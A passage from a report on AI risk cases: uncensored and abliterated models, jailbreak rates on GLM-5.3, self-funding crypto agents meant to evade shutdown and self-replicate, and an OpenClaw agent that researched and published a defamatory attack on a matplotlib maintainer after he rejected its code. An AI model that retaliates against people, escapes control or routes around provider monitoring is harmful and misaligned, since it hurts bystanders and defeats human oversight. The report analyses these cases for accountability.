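Publishers' descriptions give some idea of demand. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions of their 11,598 models for stated purposes, and many models had more than one. Sexual or other explicit role-play appeared in 3,446 and explicit storytelling in 2,369, compared with 413 for offensive computer security. Medical or anatomical advice, a field in which cautious models sometimes refuse reasonable questions, appeared in 390. People may use the models for purposes that aren't advertised, but the descriptions suggest that Hartford was right about what many users wanted.

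The researchers also found 52 commercial websites that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered explicit role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. Lin and colleagues class both as malicious, which puts legal erotica for adults in the same category as malware. Of 229 free programs on GitHub that used uncensored models, they considered only 14 malicious, all of them for explicit role-play or storytelling. Most of the 229 offered uncensored chat, and others did ordinary jobs such as processing documents or running a voice assistant.

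Criminals have also shown interest in uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings involving such models on three underground forums. Twenty advertised finished applications, and in the rest, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the paid ones. NPR reports that when someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get past a model's guardrails so that AI could make scam calls, another user recommended Heretic. According to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research bombing Trump Tower. These posts show interest, but they do not show that the scam calls took place, or that the person in the chat room had learned anything correct or was telling the truth.

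The benefits of modified models are as hard to weigh as the harm, because the evidence for legitimate use is no more systematic. Hartford, Schwartz and Hunter have between them named plausible uses in fiction, security research and police work, and some companies publish uncensored models built for security work. But nobody has measured how much time modified models save such users or how many of them could have managed with an ordinary model.

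### How far open models lag behind closed ones

An altered model is only about as capable as the model it came from. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

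The lag depends on the day of measurement. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since. Raschka also compares only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in computer security. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is compatible with this result because it concerned two other models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and used different tests.

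Most hobbyists' altered models are further behind than any of these figures suggest. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good home graphics card, while Ergo has about 1.1 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on such a card match the best closed models within a year. Someone who wants a larger altered model has to rent computers or pay a service such as Abliteration.

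The gap gives defenders time to prepare. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that the selected users of Anthropic's Mythos model found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, they judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Working attacks are much better evidence of danger than a compliance rate.

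With some recent models, an attacker may not need a hobbyist's help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive computer security or in biology with possible military or criminal uses. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for a competitor, and the intact model refused about 90% of requests in the public tests that Anthropic ran. Both results can be right if the model refuses plain requests but complies with disguised ones. In that case, abliteration saves the attacker some trouble, but the developer's decision to publish such a capable model matters more.

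### Harm that leads back to a release

Blaming a hobbyist's release for a particular harm requires evidence that the offender used that modified model and could not have done the same without it. Few cases come close to meeting this standard. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths. That total includes AI tools of every kind, and it does not establish that the attacks depended on AI. NPR notes that people have also planned mass violence with popular chatbots that had their guardrails in place.

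The clearest example of a service using modified models is Muah.AI, which offers erotic role-play and has more than 14,000 active users. Lin and colleagues used discussions among those users to identify two of its models as compressed copies of Hartford's Dolphin models under new names. Journalists who examined hacked data from the service reported finding prompts that described child sexual abuse. Hartford had expected businesses to add their own limits to his models. Muah.AI banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users disguised their prompts to evade the rules.

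Even here, the evidence does not show which model answered the abusive prompts, and the service offered several, including GPT-4 for customers on more expensive plans. If Hartford had never released Dolphin, Muah.AI could have chosen another uncensored model, as most similar services did. His release probably made the business a little easier to run.

The sellers of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, claimed that it ran on GPT-J, a model from EleutherAI, the research group that Leahy co-founded. If that is true, any harm it did traces back to a small group's decision to publish a model, not to the removal of safety training. Leahy had faced the same kind of decision with GPT-2. But sellers of criminal software are unreliable sources, and their advertisements do not show what buyers achieved with the chatbot.

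None of these sources documents a death, an attack or a fraud that would not have happened without a hobbyist's altered model. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions of 2023, since people have had such models for more than three years. It is weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which are far more capable. Prosecutions usually follow the conduct by months or years, as Tech Against Terrorism points out. Heretic dates only from 2025, so any serious crime committed with a model altered using it may not have reached court yet.

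## Agents with their own crypto wallets, 2024 to 2026

An agent such as ChaosGPT normally stops when its operator switches off the computer or doesn't pay a bill. Starting in 2024, several builders tried to end this dependence by giving agents their own cryptocurrency.

### What a wallet changes

A bank has to know who its customers are, and it can block payments, freeze accounts and often reverse mistaken transfers. A program has no legal identity, so it can only use a bank account that a person lends it. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for turning agents into independent economic actors, treats this reliance on a human sponsor as one of the basic limits on agents.

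A large network of computers, rather than a bank, keeps the shared record of cryptocurrency payments, called the blockchain. Anyone who has the secret key to an address on it can spend the money there without giving a name or proving that they are human. A crypto wallet is software that stores such keys. An agent with a wallet can therefore receive payments and pay for the servers and language models it needs to keep running, since some companies that sell these accept cryptocurrency.

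Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm*, argue that such access makes harm harder to stop and undo. In their main hypothetical example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that even its creator usually cannot alter. The scheme could keep attracting victims after someone shut down the agent. They also list more ordinary mishaps that really happened. An agent named Lobstar Wilde, which was supposed to tip someone $100, sent tokens worth $450,000, and an attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into handing over $100,000 worth of cryptocurrency.

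Exchanges and stablecoin issuers still have some control over agents' money. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars often have to identify their customers. Agents pay mostly in stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar, because other cryptocurrencies change in value too quickly to plan around. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), the stablecoin issuers Circle and Tether can freeze tokens and do so to enforce sanctions.

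### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, made the first famous agent of this kind while looking for new ideas. In early 2024 he set two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus talking to each other endlessly and published the conversations on a website called Infinite Backrooms. In one of about 9,000 conversations, the models invented a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene picture from early internet shock sites.

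That July, Ayrey trained a model on his own conversations with Claude, hoping to create a copy of himself that could keep talking to Claude. A coding error filled the training data with remarks that had made Claude refuse. Pirate Wires reports that the model resembled Ayrey as a crude, attention-seeking teenager. He gave the model, which became known as Truth Terminal, an account on X, where it gained 8,000 followers in a week. One of the first was Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm had funded Hartford's uncensored models the year before. After a public exchange with the account, Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin.

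On 10 October somebody launched a token called GOAT, inspired by Truth Terminal's posts about goatse. The account endorsed it, and the token's market value reached $300 million within two weeks and later peaked at $1.3 billion. These figures are the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so they greatly exceed what the holders could have got by selling. Fans and promoters also sent free tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet, which soon held about half a million dollars' worth and later several million.

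The evidence suggests that Truth Terminal did not issue GOAT itself. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, credit an anonymous developer, and Ettinger, in *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*, attributes it to people supposedly unconnected with Ayrey. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, write that Truth Terminal did issue it.

Truth Terminal wrote its own posts, and Ayrey told The Defiant that he put no messages into its prompts (*Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*). But he approved the posts before they appeared, according to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, and he watched the account to shape what the model learned. He said in October 2024 that he had deleted only two posts, though he later mentioned others that he doesn't let it publish. Strangers also influenced it. Someone once got Truth Terminal to promote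 a token by threatening to throw the model into a bathtub with a microwave, and Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency promoters.

The model had even less control over the money. Ayrey said that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. In January 2025 he set up a foundation through which human custodians can help Truth Terminal enter into contracts. Ayrey also sold its holdings of Fartcoin, another joke token, on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly", as Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future*. A sceptic quoted by Ettinger pointed out that the wallet was full because people had sent it coins for free. Truth Terminal is good evidence that a model's writing can attract money, but people gave, traded and held the coins.

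### Spore.fun

Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala Network, which provides secure computing for cryptocurrency projects, tried to leave people out of the process. On 25 December 2024 they launched Spore.fun, which they described as a "Hunger Games for AI agents".

Each agent started by issuing its own token, and the proceeds paid for its computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly different settings, such as how often to post. If the token did not reach that value by a deadline, such as 14 days, the agent had to destroy itself and leave any remaining money to a common fund. The agents ran inside trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor that hide a program even from the machine's owner, so in principle nobody could read or seize the keys to an agent's wallet.

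The builders hoped to solve an old problem in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in computers. Simulated organisms usually evolve for a while and then stop producing anything new, perhaps because they have exhausted a simple, closed environment. Real markets and social media keep changing, so the builders thought agents there might keep evolving.

Hu and Rong observed the experiment from January to April 2025. They interviewed two of the developers and analysed blockchain records and 17,214 posts by the original agent, nearly 95% of them replies to other accounts. The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By 18 May all 13 descendants were gone, but the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. Hu and Rong acknowledge that five generations were too few to show lasting evolution.

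Speculators affected the agents' survival more than anything the agents inherited. They bought heavily into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as these went on sale. Other traders and bots, known as snipers, watched the wallets that paid for new launches and bought the first tokens before ordinary buyers could. The developers first tried a patch that spread the money over seven possible launches, which annoyed legitimate buyers, and then one that abandoned a launch if the early buying looked suspicious. Trolls also repeated an insult so many times that it filled an agent's stored memories and the agent began repeating it too.

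Adam and Eve ran the same code but replied in opposite ways when a developer proposed giving their offspring traits suggested by the community. Adam's post rejected any "human-interaction features", while Eve's welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the two agents' stored conversations and to chance, not to intention. Tong then based two sets of rules on the posts, under which Adam's descendants would have no protection from snipers and Eve's would accept proposals from people.

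People did much of the work, although one of the project's principles was that "AI must be created only by AI". The developers designed the life cycle, repaired it when snipers threatened to end it, and kept a kill switch that could terminate any agent. Token holders voted on the purpose and characteristics of child agents, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). X could suspend an agent's account and required users of its developer tools to have a verified phone number. The money came from human buyers, some of whom probably lost it when the market fell. Hu and Rong ask who should be responsible for such losses, especially when a grandchild of the original agent causes them, and whether researchers should run such experiments in public.

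### Automaton

Sigil Wen released Automaton in February 2026 under the name Conway Research. The agent was meant to survive by earning money from useful work, and the project's *automaton* page says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The page describes a "sovereign AI agent" with "No human operator required".

Automaton runs in the usual agent loop but has a wallet for receiving cryptocurrency and paying for its own computing. It can manage servers, register web addresses, rewrite parts of itself and start copies, which also need money to run. Its written constitution contains three rules that the agent cannot change. AI Explorer summarises them in *Automaton* as doing no harm, creating value and being transparent.

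A person still has to download, install and start the program, and someone has to supply its first money. Wen reported on the project's page buying more servers for Conway Cloud to provide "more homes for automatons". An agent that runs there depends on Wen much as an ordinary program depends on its hosting company.

The constitution is also weaker than it sounds. Automaton's code is public, so anyone can remove the rules from their own copy before starting it, even if the agent can't. A rule against harm works only if the language model recognises harm, and the need to pay for computing pushes the agent towards whatever earns most. Qu, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that an agent built for honest work could drift into spam or fraud if that paid better.

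The main tests of Automaton are how much its agents earn after costs and how long they run before someone has to top up their wallets. The project's own description is poor evidence of either. Two months after Automaton's launch, Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents of any kind could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and noted "the current absence of fully self-sovereign agents".

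COAI Research's *Position*, a critique of Automaton, is concerned with gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence little by little as AI systems take over economic activity. A few agents that struggle to pay for their servers don't pose this danger. The danger would be more serious if such agents were profitable, because their builders would then have a reason to make many more.

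### Hobbyists, companies and believers

"Hobbyist" describes Ayrey fairly well in the summer of 2024, when he experimented with chatbots in his spare time. He thought of Truth Terminal partly as performance art, and Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* quotes him calling himself "not a crypto person at all". The word fits him less well after his laboratory, Upward Spiral, raised $500,000 from investors, as All Global News' *Truth Terminal* reports. It hardly fits Tong, who had Phala's staff and technology, or Wen, who could buy servers for other people's agents.

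Profit and publicity are hard to separate from belief in these projects. Spore.fun's agents paid for computing on Phala's network, so every successful agent was a customer of Phala and an advertisement for it. Wen likewise supplied servers that Automaton's agents could run on. But some people want independent AI for its own sake. In *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain*, Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami (2024) describe a self-copying program intended as a first step towards an agent that "lives for itself, not as a tool for humans". They first tried it in 2022 on a test network, where the coins have no real value. Spore.fun could have run a similar trial without risking anyone's savings, but a test network would not have had the real market that its builders wanted to study.

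Ayrey defends his project by arguing that strange and sometimes harmful bots are coming anyway, and that Truth Terminal was a "shot across the bow from the future". He thinks a few AIs owned by large companies would be more dangerous than a wide variety of AIs that communities have trained on their own values. He also argues that one malicious person would find it harder to dominate public discussion if enough well-behaved AIs took part. Upward Spiral plans to let users see what goes into the training of their models.

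Variety may well help against propaganda, since people who hear many voices depend less on any one of them, but it does little for someone who has lost their savings to a fraudulent agent. Building in the open helps others find faults, as happened with Spore.fun, but it also gives the design to people who may leave out the safeguards. Even if such agents are inevitable, each builder can still choose whether to keep a way to stop them.

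### What an agent needs to survive alone

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it can work without supervision, pay its own costs, move or copy itself to other computers, and adapt when conditions change. Most agents today can at most work without supervision. An agent that could also pay its own costs would still stop if its hosting company switched off its server. If it had copies at several companies, it could keep running after any one of them shut it down.

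To pay its way, an agent needs an expected income at least equal to its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transactions) + C(failed attempts)

The paper's examples show how tight this budget can be. One builder said an agent had earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, according to its developer. An agent with those earnings and running costs would have $32 a week left for everything else. Many existing crypto agents avoid this problem by issuing joke tokens, but that income disappears when traders lose interest or a platform changes its rules.

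Similarly, copying can continue only if new copies appear faster than hosting companies and others remove old ones. Spore.fun did not meet this condition, since all 13 of its descendants had disappeared within five months.

Qu and colleagues think reliability is the main technical obstacle. In a long job, an agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small error near the start can ruin everything that follows. An agent that rewrites itself to fix one problem may also lose the ability to do something it used to do well. In a 2025 test on freelance projects such as architectural design and 3D modelling, one of the best agents completed only 2.5% of them to a professional standard.

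That score is already old. Allen and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cites a more recent METR estimate of about four months. An agent would also only need to be good at one narrow trade that covers its costs, and falling computing prices make that easier.

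### Who could stop one

In June 2026 the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group, warned of "unstoppable autonomous agents" in a short passage of a survey by Allen and colleagues. The survey runs to over 100 pages and is the work of more than two dozen scientists, according to the University of Bern (2026), whose researchers contributed. Ari Juels, one of its editors, had made a similar case with Marino, so the two warnings are not independent.

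According to the survey, such an agent could arise if someone deliberately launched it to keep running, or if an agent built for ordinary work escaped and copied itself. In tests, existing models had already made working copies of themselves on the same machine. The survey reports that they could not yet copy themselves to outside machines, partly because they had trouble with hosting companies' identity checks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which appeared in May, suggests that an agent could avoid these checks by breaking into a computer, which requires neither an account nor a wallet.

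Several people could have stopped the three agents described here. Ayrey could have closed Truth Terminal's account, Tong's team had a kill switch, and Wen could turn off Conway Cloud's servers. A company that supplies an agent's language model can refuse further requests, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze its funds. But outsiders first have to notice the agent and work out which accounts belong to it. An agent would escape most of these controls if it ran an open-weight model on servers from several companies and paid in a currency without an issuer. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control can make such agents rarer but cannot rule them out. Making them rarer would still help, because investigators could concentrate on a few cases.

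*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) notes that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not foresee software making payments with no human involved. American financial rules put most duties on businesses that exchange or transmit cryptocurrency, not on its users, and an agent with its own keys looks like a user. When an agent causes harm, courts can pursue its developer or operator, but this is difficult if that person is anonymous or the agent has changed a great deal since its launch. Qu and colleagues suggest letting courts seize an agent's funds while keeping the people who deployed it legally responsible, so that nobody can use the agent to avoid liability.

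Marino and Juels propose spending limits, wallets that need a human signature for each payment, and kill switches in smart contracts. These safeguards would suit builders worried about accidents, such as Lobstar Wilde's $450,000 tip. They would not restrain someone who wants an unstoppable agent, unless exchanges and stablecoin issuers imposed similar checks.

A builder's motive may affect how easy an agent is to stop. Qu and colleagues expect that early builders will want the profits, and so will share a wallet with their agents or take a cut of the earnings. A shared wallet also lets the builder cut off an agent's money. Someone who believes AI should be independent, or who just wants to see what happens, has more reason to give each copy its own wallet and leave it running unsupervised.

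## The agent that attacked a software maintainer, February 2026

An agent with no money of its own can still run unsupervised if its operator pays the bills but stops checking what it does. In February 2026, an agent running this way published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator later claimed that nobody had told the agent to do so.

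### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 under a different name. The user chooses a language model, gives the agent access to accounts such as email, and sends it instructions through a messaging app. A timer called the heartbeat can restart the agent every few hours, so it may keep working for days without a new instruction. Krebs on Security (2026), a computer security news site, says OpenClaw is designed to take the initiative for its user. OpenClaw agents sometimes do things the user doesn't want. One deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*.

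Each agent has a personality file, SOUL.md, written in ordinary English, which the model reads at the start of every session. Both the operator and the agent can edit it. The default version includes the line "You're becoming someone" and invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

On 28 January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened for such agents, with humans officially allowed only to watch. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. In some posts, agents founded a religion based on crustaceans or declared humanity obsolete. Many people took these posts as signs that the agents were developing minds of their own.

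Ning Li of Tsinghua University tested this idea using the timing of agents' posts. An agent running on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who keeps prompting it will make the intervals less regular. For each agent, *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) divides the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggests that the agent was running by itself, and one above 1 suggests human involvement. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 54.8% as human-influenced, 15.3% as autonomous and 29.9% as unclear.

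These are shares of agents, not of posts, and a person who prompts an agent has not necessarily written its words. Timing is also an imperfect sign of human prompting, since any agent would post irregularly if its computer kept going to sleep. Li's best supporting evidence comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, after which operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours after the restart, well above their usual share. But they were no more likely than other agents to post advertising or other material that might suggest human involvement.

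Li traced six of the themes that had made Moltbook famous, including the religion, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. So when an agent does something dramatic, a person may well have prompted it. A person may also have prompted the attack on Shambaugh.

### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. People download it about 130 million times a month, according to *The AI agent that bit back*, an article from the Berlin research institute HIIG. On 10 February, an agent called MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* reports that tests suggested a speed gain of about 36%.

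Shambaugh declined the change the same day, because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. Volunteers check every submission, and AI tools can produce far more code than the volunteers have time to read. The maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than making the change himself would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later concluded that the speed gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

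The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog. The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, blamed his decision on ego and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. On GitHub the agent linked to the post and added, "Judge the code, not the coder," according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

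On GitHub, Shambaugh called this a "wholly inappropriate response" to a rejected submission, but he offered the agent "grace" because people and agents were still working out how to deal with one another. On 11 February an apology appeared that began, "I crossed a line." The agent kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story, but had to retract its article because it included quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh.

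Shambaugh coped fairly well with the attack. He recognised that an agent had written the piece, so he did not fear being pursued by an obsessive stranger, and he had the time and knowledge to publish a detailed reply that day. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), he warns that the next thousand people "won't be ready". Someone without his technical background might have been frightened or accepted the code to make the attack stop.

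### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent had instructions to look for projects, submit code, answer comments and write frequently on a blog, which let the operator follow its work without receiving messages.

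The operator described supervising the agent minimally and sending it replies of "five to ten words". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with some version of "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently because the operator left out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional", then left it running for six more days, for reasons the statement does not give.

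The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

Some of the operator's technical choices show more care. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. It also switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything it was doing, which made it harder for any of them to notice a problem. The operator had evidently considered what the agent might do to its owner, but the people who would receive its code and comments had no similar protection.

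### How a personality file can lead to an attack

MJ Rathbun's personality file contains no instruction to harm anyone. It opens, "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Its instructions are to have strong opinions, support free speech, and not "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Under its "only real rule", the agent must not be an asshole or leak private information, and "everything else is fair game".

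If a model is continuing a text about a proud programmer who never backs down, and a stranger rejects his work, an angry public complaint is a plausible next step because people have written many such complaints online. Shambaugh gave a similar explanation of the attack to Weiss (2026) in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview for an actuaries' magazine. He thought the agent had played the part it was given, copying some of the worst human behaviour instead of the best, and had not gone far outside its limits.

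Shambaugh was surprised by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave often use elaborate tricks to get around its safety training, but this file used none. A blogger he quotes called it "a very tame configuration".

The explanation is plausible but hard to prove from one incident. The file also included an instruction not to be an asshole, which the agent broke when it attacked. No outsider knows which of the models was running at the time, and another might have accepted the rejection politely. The operator's other instructions may have mattered just as much. The operator had told the agent to blog about its work, which gave it somewhere to publish a grievance, and the instruction "dont ask me" removed a person's chance to stop it.

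It is also unclear who wrote the file. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read like a model's writing. The operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook early on, and may have rewritten parts of its own character after reading what other agents posted there. If so, its instructions had changed without anyone checking them.

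### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction. His main evidence is its activity on GitHub, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. The research and the long posts came too fast for a person working by hand, and their style was unlike the operator's rambling, misspelt statement. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator had wanted to cause trouble.

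Shambaugh thinks there is a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved. The operator is anonymous, had a reason to play down their role, and released no logs that could confirm their story. They could have messaged the agent during those 59 hours. They might have wanted attention or money. Somebody launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency token within two hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh thinks it was more likely an unconnected opportunist.

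Shambaugh gives the remaining 5% to the possibility that a person wrote the post, or produced it with an ordinary chatbot, and pretended an agent had done it. His evidence is that no agent was known to have done this before, and that Li had found so much human involvement on Moltbook. Li's figure is a share of agents that people seem to have prompted, though Shambaugh takes it as a share of activity by "humans masquerading as bots". It therefore fits his second explanation better than this one.

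The 59-hour record is good evidence against a human impostor. It helps much less in choosing between the other two explanations, because an agent that received one short order to hit back would have left almost the same record. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that an operator could easily have told it to. Shambaugh also argues that the attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that no person was paying attention, but The Register found that someone or something had removed the post from the blog. Shambaugh's preference for the first explanation therefore depends a good deal on whether the operator's story is credible, and 75% seems about as high as the evidence allows.

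### Harm that nobody chose

If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, they never considered whether to attack Shambaugh. Their lone act was to leave an agent unsupervised among people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, which led to harm that nobody chose. Someone who publishes a model, by contrast, decides on that release and can consider its likely effects beforehand, as Leahy did with GPT-2. The operator had given the agent a useful goal, but it still did more damage than ChaosGPT, which hurt nobody despite being given a murderous one.

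Even a polite agent would predictably have taken up the volunteer maintainers' time, which matplotlib's rule was meant to prevent. The operator could have asked a few projects whether they wanted to take part, or read each post before it went online.

Unlike someone who has published a model, the operator could also have stopped the agent at any time. Leaving it on after learning of the attack was a new decision, and harder to excuse than the original carelessness. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too curious about the experiment to end it. The account stopped posting on GitHub around the time he asked the operator to shut the agent down.

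Shambaugh thinks exactly how autonomous the agent was matters little to the rest of the public. Either way, one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people cheaply. A reader of his blog objected that if nobody cares who was behind an attack, people can pass off deliberate abuse as a software error. The reader has a point, since the law generally treats deliberate and careless harm differently.

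### Who is legally responsible

People are negligent when they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, whatever they intended. Many crimes require intent to cause harm, or something close to it, but a victim who sues for compensation can often succeed by proving negligence. Under strict liability, someone must pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution.

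The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because an AI agent has no intentions in the legal sense, responsibility should fall on the people and companies that use it. They would judge these users by their conduct rather than their intentions, and would require at least as much care from someone using a program as from someone using a human assistant. They add that a person can be liable for supervising an agent badly, a description that closely fits MJ Rathbun's operator. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, also finds that AI mostly fits traditional law on compensation for harm, though many scholars think it is too unpredictable for the existing rules. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main basis for AI cases because it is flexible enough to suit a technology with so many uses.

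A negligence claim would depend partly on whether the operator should have foreseen trouble. In the operator's defence, Shambaugh and The Register knew of no earlier case in which an agent had retaliated against someone who stood in its way by attacking their reputation. But agents had already annoyed strangers in other ways. Willison recalls that a project called AI Village sent prominent programmers unwanted "acts of kindness" in December. A reasonable person might also have foreseen that an agent with orders to blog, argue and never back down would eventually write something unpleasant about someone. For the six days after the attack, the operator could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

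Shambaugh would still need to show a legal wrong, and he does not think the post was libellous. He told Weiss that the false parts did him no serious damage and that some of the damaging parts were technically true. American courts have offered little guidance. Most defamation claims over AI output are settled, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025). In one that reached a judgment, a radio host lost because the journalist who read ChatGPT's false statements about him never believed them. That defence would be weaker in a case over a public blog post that persuaded many readers.

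During 2026 several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The legal debate that followed also matters to hobbyists. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that the main American law against hacking punishes people who "knowingly" enter a computer without permission, and that former prosecutors disagree about whether a careless company could face charges. Kash Patel, the FBI director, has suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who build such systems to commit crimes, which would make it unlikely to pursue an operator who was merely inattentive.

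Civil claims look more promising. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for leaving its cage unlocked, even if the owner didn't want it to hurt anyone. Some experts would go further and apply strict liability to companies whose agents escape, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo expects foreseeability to become easier to prove "now that it's begun to happen". He was discussing hacking, but the next operator whose agent attacks someone's reputation will also find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

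*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by the end of September OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic had warned that liability for autonomous AI was still legally open. The head of the US Federal Trade Commission has refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). That leaves open how to divide the blame among the operator, the developers of the agent software and the company that supplied the model. OpenClaw's developers may bear some of the blame because its default file encourages an agent to have opinions and to rewrite its own character.

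A victim also has to find the operator. GitHub allows automated accounts if the account holder takes responsibility for their actions, but it asks only for a valid email address. Shambaugh told Weiss that he would need court orders against both GitHub and Google, and might then reach a person. He wants platforms to require agents to carry identification that links them to their operators. Such a rule would be hard to apply to software that anyone can run at home, and honest operators would lose some privacy. But GitHub hosted both MJ Rathbun's account and its blog, so it could have required the operator's name before the agent published anything.

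## Whether these cases fit the unilateralist's curse

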